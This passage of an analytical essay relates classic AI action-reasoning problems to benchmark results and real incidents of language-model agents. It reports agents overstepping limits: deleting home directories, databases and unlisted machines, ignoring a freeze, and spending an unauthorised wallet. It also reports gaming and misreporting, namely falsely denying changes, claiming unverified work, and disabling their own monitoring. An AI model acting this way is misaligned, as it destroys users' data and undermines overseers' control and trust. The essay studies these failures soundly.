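| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.33 | 38.8% | 61.9% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.12 | 35.5% | 70.3% | 29.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 52.26 | 38.8% | 59.9% | 57.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 51.99 | 38.6% | 66.5% | 48.1% |

Answers drifted from the premise, for example by reverting to the actual world, less often than they left gaps in the causal story. A typical weak answer accepts that smartphones never caught on and lists plausible consequences, but doesn't explain how one leads to another. The scoring checks whether an explanation is explicit and complete, so an answer can lose points for leaving out a step that the model would have got right. GPT-5.5's score, the highest, therefore doesn't mean that a third of its conclusions were false.

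### Familiar puzzles, ambiguous questions and model judges

Tweety, Nixon and the blocks have appeared in papers and textbooks for decades, so a model may know the answers without inferring them. Kirkpatrick and Sterken could not rule this out. Invented words like "zarpies" remove the familiar facts, but the literature still discusses the pattern of inference at length. Handa and colleagues suspected that GPT-4o had learned the standard effects of actions in their planning domains, and that it left out the indirect effects because the researchers had added those themselves.

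The MemoReason comparison gives a rough idea of how much familiar material can help. Over all the questions, the nine models scored between 1.3 and 5.3 points higher on the real texts than on the invented ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 95.67 per cent on the real texts to 92.30 per cent on the invented ones, which means it made 1.78 times as many mistakes on the invented texts.

Some questions also have more than one reasonable answer, even though the answer key accepts only one. In the Eiffel Tower example, a person could imagine that the border had moved, which would put the tower in Italy, or that the Italians had founded a different city called Paris, in which case the tower might not exist. The examiner has to choose which facts stay the same, and a model loses the point if its answer reflects a different choice. Wording also affects results on questions about defaults.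 When Kirkpatrick and Sterken rephrased one of their patterns, some versions produced almost the same results across models, but one produced results with no correlation to the original. Questions about programs avoid much of this ambiguity because they can specify exactly which value to change and which to keep.

A language model scores another model's answers most reliably when it has a correct answer to compare them with. Tighidet and colleagues gave a model the correct answers so it could score responses that did not match them word for word, and its scores matched human judgments in all 200 examples checked. Wang and colleagues had no correct answers to give their judge, GPT-5.4, whose overall scores had a correlation of 0.83 with human scores, compared with 0.94 between human scorers. GPT-5.4 also comes from the same company as GPT-5.5, the model it ranked first, which is a reason to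 be more cautious about the ranking than about the general level of the scores.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are the newest models in any of these tests, and their developers have since released stronger ones. Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested no models newer than 2024, and Ishay and Lee tested none newer than 2025. Low scores from those years are poor evidence about current systems. Comparisons of one model's scores on different questions will probably stay useful for longer, because they show what makes a question harder: a hidden value, a familiar word with a new meaning, or several outcomes to track.

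### Which failures resemble an anomalous extension

An anomalous extension satisfies every written axiom. A model that reverts to the actual world makes a different kind of error, because it drops a premise it was told to accept. For example, a model told to suppose that lava is safe may still answer that it kills. Even the rule that gave the wrong answer about Nixon and the button kept the supposition that he pressed it. Adding more axioms about lava would not help if the model ignores the ones it already has.

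A model that treats an open question as settled, by assuming one value for a hidden variable, comes closer to what Reiter proposed, which was that a reasoner pick one extension and work within it. If the value fits the evidence, the conclusion is consistent with everything the model knows, but the model is wrong to present it as the only possibility. In the shooting story, by contrast, a reasoner that suspends judgement also fails.

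Among direct answers, the closest match would be a model accepting all the premises but choosing the unintended outcome without evidence for it. The high scores on the penguin pattern and related patterns suggest that the better models of 2024 rarely did this in short, familiar cases. None of the scores above isolates this choice in a longer story about actions. A more direct test would retell the shooting or suitcase story with unfamiliar objects and count how often a model chose the unintended outcome.

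However, something very like an anomalous extension can occur when a language model writes a logic program. Ishay and Lee examined the failures that remained on three sets of logic puzzles after the models had revised their programs. In 127 of 258 cases, the solver found an answer that satisfied every rule in the program but was not the answer to the puzzle, because the rules allowed an outcome that the puzzle did not. The cause was probably different from that in the shooting story, since these puzzles depend on strict constraints, and a missing or wrong constraint is enough to allow a false solution.

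Hanks and McDermott recognized their anomalous model because they already knew that Fred should die. The language model in Ishay and Lee's system has to detect wrong answers without having the right ones for comparison. Across all the tests, 5 per cent of the answers Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted were wrong, compared with 37 per cent of those DeepSeek V3 accepted.

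## Side effects of AI agents in real use

Agents built on language models run commands on real computers, so misjudging what an action changes can destroy data. Suppose a user asks an agent to free disk space and it deletes the only copies of some photographs. The agent may not have foreseen the loss, for instance because it took the folder for a duplicate. This resembles the frame and ramification problems. It may instead have known that these were the only copies but not that the user wanted to keep them, because nobody had said so. Missing an unstated condition like this resembles the qualification problem. Or it may have known both things and deleted the photographs anyway, which is a different fault that better knowledge of actions would not correct.

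One could distinguish between these explanations by restarting the agent just before the deletion with one more sentence in its instructions. If "these are the only copies" stops it, it had not foreseen the effect. If "keep all photographs" stops it, it did not know it had to keep them. If it deletes them despite both sentences, neither gap in its knowledge explains the deletion. Without such a rerun, one has to rely on logs and the developer's explanation.

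### Deleting the wrong folder

On 10 July 2026, the day after OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models, the investor Matt Shumer reported that an agent running the flagship version, Sol, had deleted most of the files in his home directory, the folder for a user's own files. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, the agent was doing a cleanup task. A sub-agent reviewing the work had the wrong value for $HOME, the variable that stands for the home directory, and ran a command that deletes a folder and everything in it. Shumer stopped the process partway through.

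OpenAI looked into a handful of such reports. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Thibault Sottiaux explained that the model typically tries to redefine $HOME as a temporary folder and then deletes the user's real home folder, which he called an "honest mistake". This happened most often when users had given the agent full access without a sandbox to limit what it could touch.

Sottiaux did not specify where the slip occurs, but the agent may wrongly assume that a variable keeps its new value between command-line sessions. If an agent redefines $HOME in one session and opens another, the variable has its old value there. The agent would then delete the user's files while trying to delete its own temporary ones. Sottiaux's explanation comes from the company whose product did the damage, but it is plausible because losing the home directory would not help with any task.

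Another user's report involves two faults. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes how Sol correctly finished a job for the developer Joey Kudish, then started a cleanup Kudish had not requested and passed a wrong or incomplete path to a sub-agent, which began deleting files. Passing the bad path looks like another failure to foresee an effect, but the decision to clean up was not a mistake about effects.

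An action's indirect effects can be worse than its direct ones. In April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports that the same call also deleted the backups on the storage volume, and that customers had to reconstruct months of bookings by hand. Losing the backups was an indirect effect, like the movement of a spoon when someone moves the cup it is in, but the call alone doesn't establish whether the agent expected it.

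### Three machines the user had not named

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a report on the models' safety testing, describes a case from the company's own use of Sol. A user authorized the agent to delete remote virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. The agent couldn't find those names where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, without asking. It killed active processes and forcibly removed working copies of code. Later it acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be gone, and it stopped after the user objected.

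OpenAI attributes such behaviour to overeagerness and to reading instructions too permissively, so that the model takes any action to be allowed unless somebody has clearly prohibited it. In Reiter's notation, that is a normal default:

: Allowed(a) / Allowed(a)

The user was relying on the opposite default, that the agent may not delete anything outside the list. The instruction is consistent with both defaults. In terms of Poole's distinction, the user wrote the list as one would in a modelling language, where leaving out machine 5 means "not machine 5", and the agent read it as an incomplete store of facts. This closely resembles the qualification problem, because nobody can write down every prohibition, but here the missing conditions determine whether an action is permitted, not whether it will succeed.

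This diagnosis is less certain than the one for the home directory. Active processes are a sign that somebody is using a machine. If the agent recognized that, it foresaw a loss and went ahead anyway.

### A freeze that the agent ignored

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze on all changes, but Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had also explicitly told the agent not to proceed without human approval, and SaaStr counts eleven separate warnings in capital letters.

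Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said that an agent doing development work had deleted data from the live database. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones. Lemkin had not realized that the same database served both purposes. If the agent also missed this, it may not have foreseen that it would destroy live records. That would explain the size of the loss, but not why the agent made any changes at all, since the freeze ruled them out.

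The agent said it had panicked when its queries came back empty. It also told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back, but he then recovered the data himself. The Stack considered the affair overblown and blamed Lemkin for taking the agent's word, since Replit had backups and a one-click restore. The agent was wrong about what the deletion had left intact, which anyone could check. Its explanation for the deletion deserves even less trust, because a language model can produce "I panicked" as a plausible apology whatever the actual cause.

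### Agents that considered the objection

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a June 2026 test in which a model of the GPT-5.6 Sol family needed to make a payment to complete its task. The model found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. In its written reasoning, it questioned whether it had permission to spend the money, then argued that anyone could steal funds left in public and that these were "effectively abandoned". It then made the payment. OpenAI discovered this in September.

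The agent noted both the effect and its lack of permission in its reasoning before it acted, so this is the clearest case of an agent going ahead knowingly. Forlini quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio on another incident, in which OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face. Bengio suspects that training encourages such behaviour, because a model that cheats without being detected by the scoring program is still rewarded and becomes more likely to cheat again. In another of OpenAI's cases, an agent got round a government website's access controls, and an automated grader still marked some of its answers correct. If Bengio is right, these agents resemble the one that put the vase back on the conveyor belt, which had no false beliefs but had an objective that rewarded the wrong result.

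Two incidents from October 2026 are harder to classify. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that each agent considered whether to preserve the safeguards on its work, then took a routine coding instruction as permission to weaken them. One falsely told the user that it had not done so. Both agents foresaw that the safeguards would be weakened, but they may have misjudged what they were allowed to do.

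OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence but it had no satisfying explanation. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that the company had not determined whether the agents were overzealous in following instructions or tended to evade monitoring. The false denial is only weak evidence of evasion, because models also make false reports about ordinary work. In one of the system card's examples, Sol wrote in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation when it had not.

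### How often it happens in tests

Developers can measure side effects by putting something in the environment that the agent could damage. In one of OpenAI's tests, the agent has to complete a difficult task without overwriting changes a user has made in the same environment.

| Model | Preserved the user's changes | Preserved them and completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 44% |
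| GPT-5.6 Terra | 81% | 37% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 73% | 32% |

Sol overwrote the user's changes in 17 per cent of attempts, and in another 39 per cent it preserved them but failed the task. OpenAI tested and deployed earlier models with extra prompts urging caution but dropped those prompts for GPT-5.6, so they may partly explain GPT-5.5's small lead.

In a second measurement, closer to everyday use, OpenAI had each model continue real coding sessions from inside the company from their opening parts, while another model simulated the computer's responses. A monitor then looked for actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. Sol took such actions more often than GPT-5.5. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) gives the rates of destructive behaviour as 0.019 per cent for Sol and 0.003 per cent for GPT-5.5,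 or about one in 5,300 and one in 33,000. The simulation was fairly realistic. A model asked to pick the real session out of a pair chose the simulated one 42 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

The rates of 17 per cent and 0.019 per cent are compatible, because the first test puts something fragile in the agent's way every time and most real sessions don't. Even at the lower rate, a company whose agents took 100,000 such turns a day could expect about 19 destructive ones.

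Other researchers look for harmful situations instead of estimating how common they are. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) presents OS-BLIND, a test that gives agents harmless instructions on a Linux desktop. In one example, the harm becomes apparent only partway through the task, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet continues anyway. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) has a language model propose a plausible harmful side effect of an ordinary task, and uses scores from 0 to 100 for earlier proposals to find a better one. Such searches can reveal failures before users encounter them, but the failure rate on scenarios chosen for their danger would be a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

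Even recognizing a side effect is difficult. Testers often grade an agent against a checklist written for the task, and *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) notes that no such list can cover every way a task can go wrong. An agent might book the right flight but also enrol the user in a service nobody requested. The paper's remedy is to check the whole record of the agent's actions separately for unrequested changes. Graders face the same completeness problem as the people who wrote action axioms, but they have a finished record to search.

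### What published incidents leave out

Incident reports can't be used to calculate how often agents cause side effects, because nobody publishes the number of comparable sessions in which nothing went wrong. The reported incidents are also heavily selected. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. Eighteen come from the compilers' own capability tests, where they found more than a hundred cheating solutions and kept those that seemed most interesting. Of the 24 from public sources, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, which may reflect Anthropic's openness as much as its models' behaviour. The list covers only deliberate overreach and excludes accidents like the one with the home directory, so it can't be used to estimate what share of side effects are deliberate.

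Developers also miss incidents or report them late. Forlini notes that most of the 19 cases OpenAI had disclosed by mid-October happened in May or June, and that the company discovered or disclosed them months later. Fortune (2026) reports that no US law requires such disclosure, though the EU's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents.

The reasoning an agent writes before it acts is better evidence of whether a side effect was deliberate than an apology afterwards, but it can be incomplete. When OpenAI tested Sol with broken tools, its reasoning sometimes included a plan to disclose the problem, but its final answer presented unverified work as finished. An agent may therefore take an effect into account without mentioning it in its written reasoning, which would make a deliberate act look like an accident.

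### Long tasks as counterevidence

In practice, the frame problem does not stop agents from doing useful work. Agents could not finish long jobs without a working grasp of what their actions leave unchanged. If an agent had a 1 per cent chance at each step of making a fatal mistake about the state of its files, it would finish fewer than one in a hundred 500-step jobs. Yet Fortune reported in July 2025 that Claude Opus 4 had written code on its own for nearly seven hours, and agents have improved a great deal since. The low rate of destructive actions in OpenAI's simulation also suggests that agents have this grasp.

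This is probably partly because a coding agent doesn't have to infer everything that stays the same after an action. It can list the files again, rerun the tests and correct its picture of the project, which the reasoner in the shooting story could not do. Checking helps least with irreversible actions, because the data may already be gone when the agent looks.

Finishing a job is also evidence only that an agent can handle the facts the job depends on. The unsaved work on machine 6 didn't affect whether the cleanup succeeded, just as a vase that doesn't affect the reward falls outside Richens and Everitt's theorem. An agent could therefore become very good at long tasks and still be careless about things that matter only to the user, unless its training or instructions make those things part of the task.
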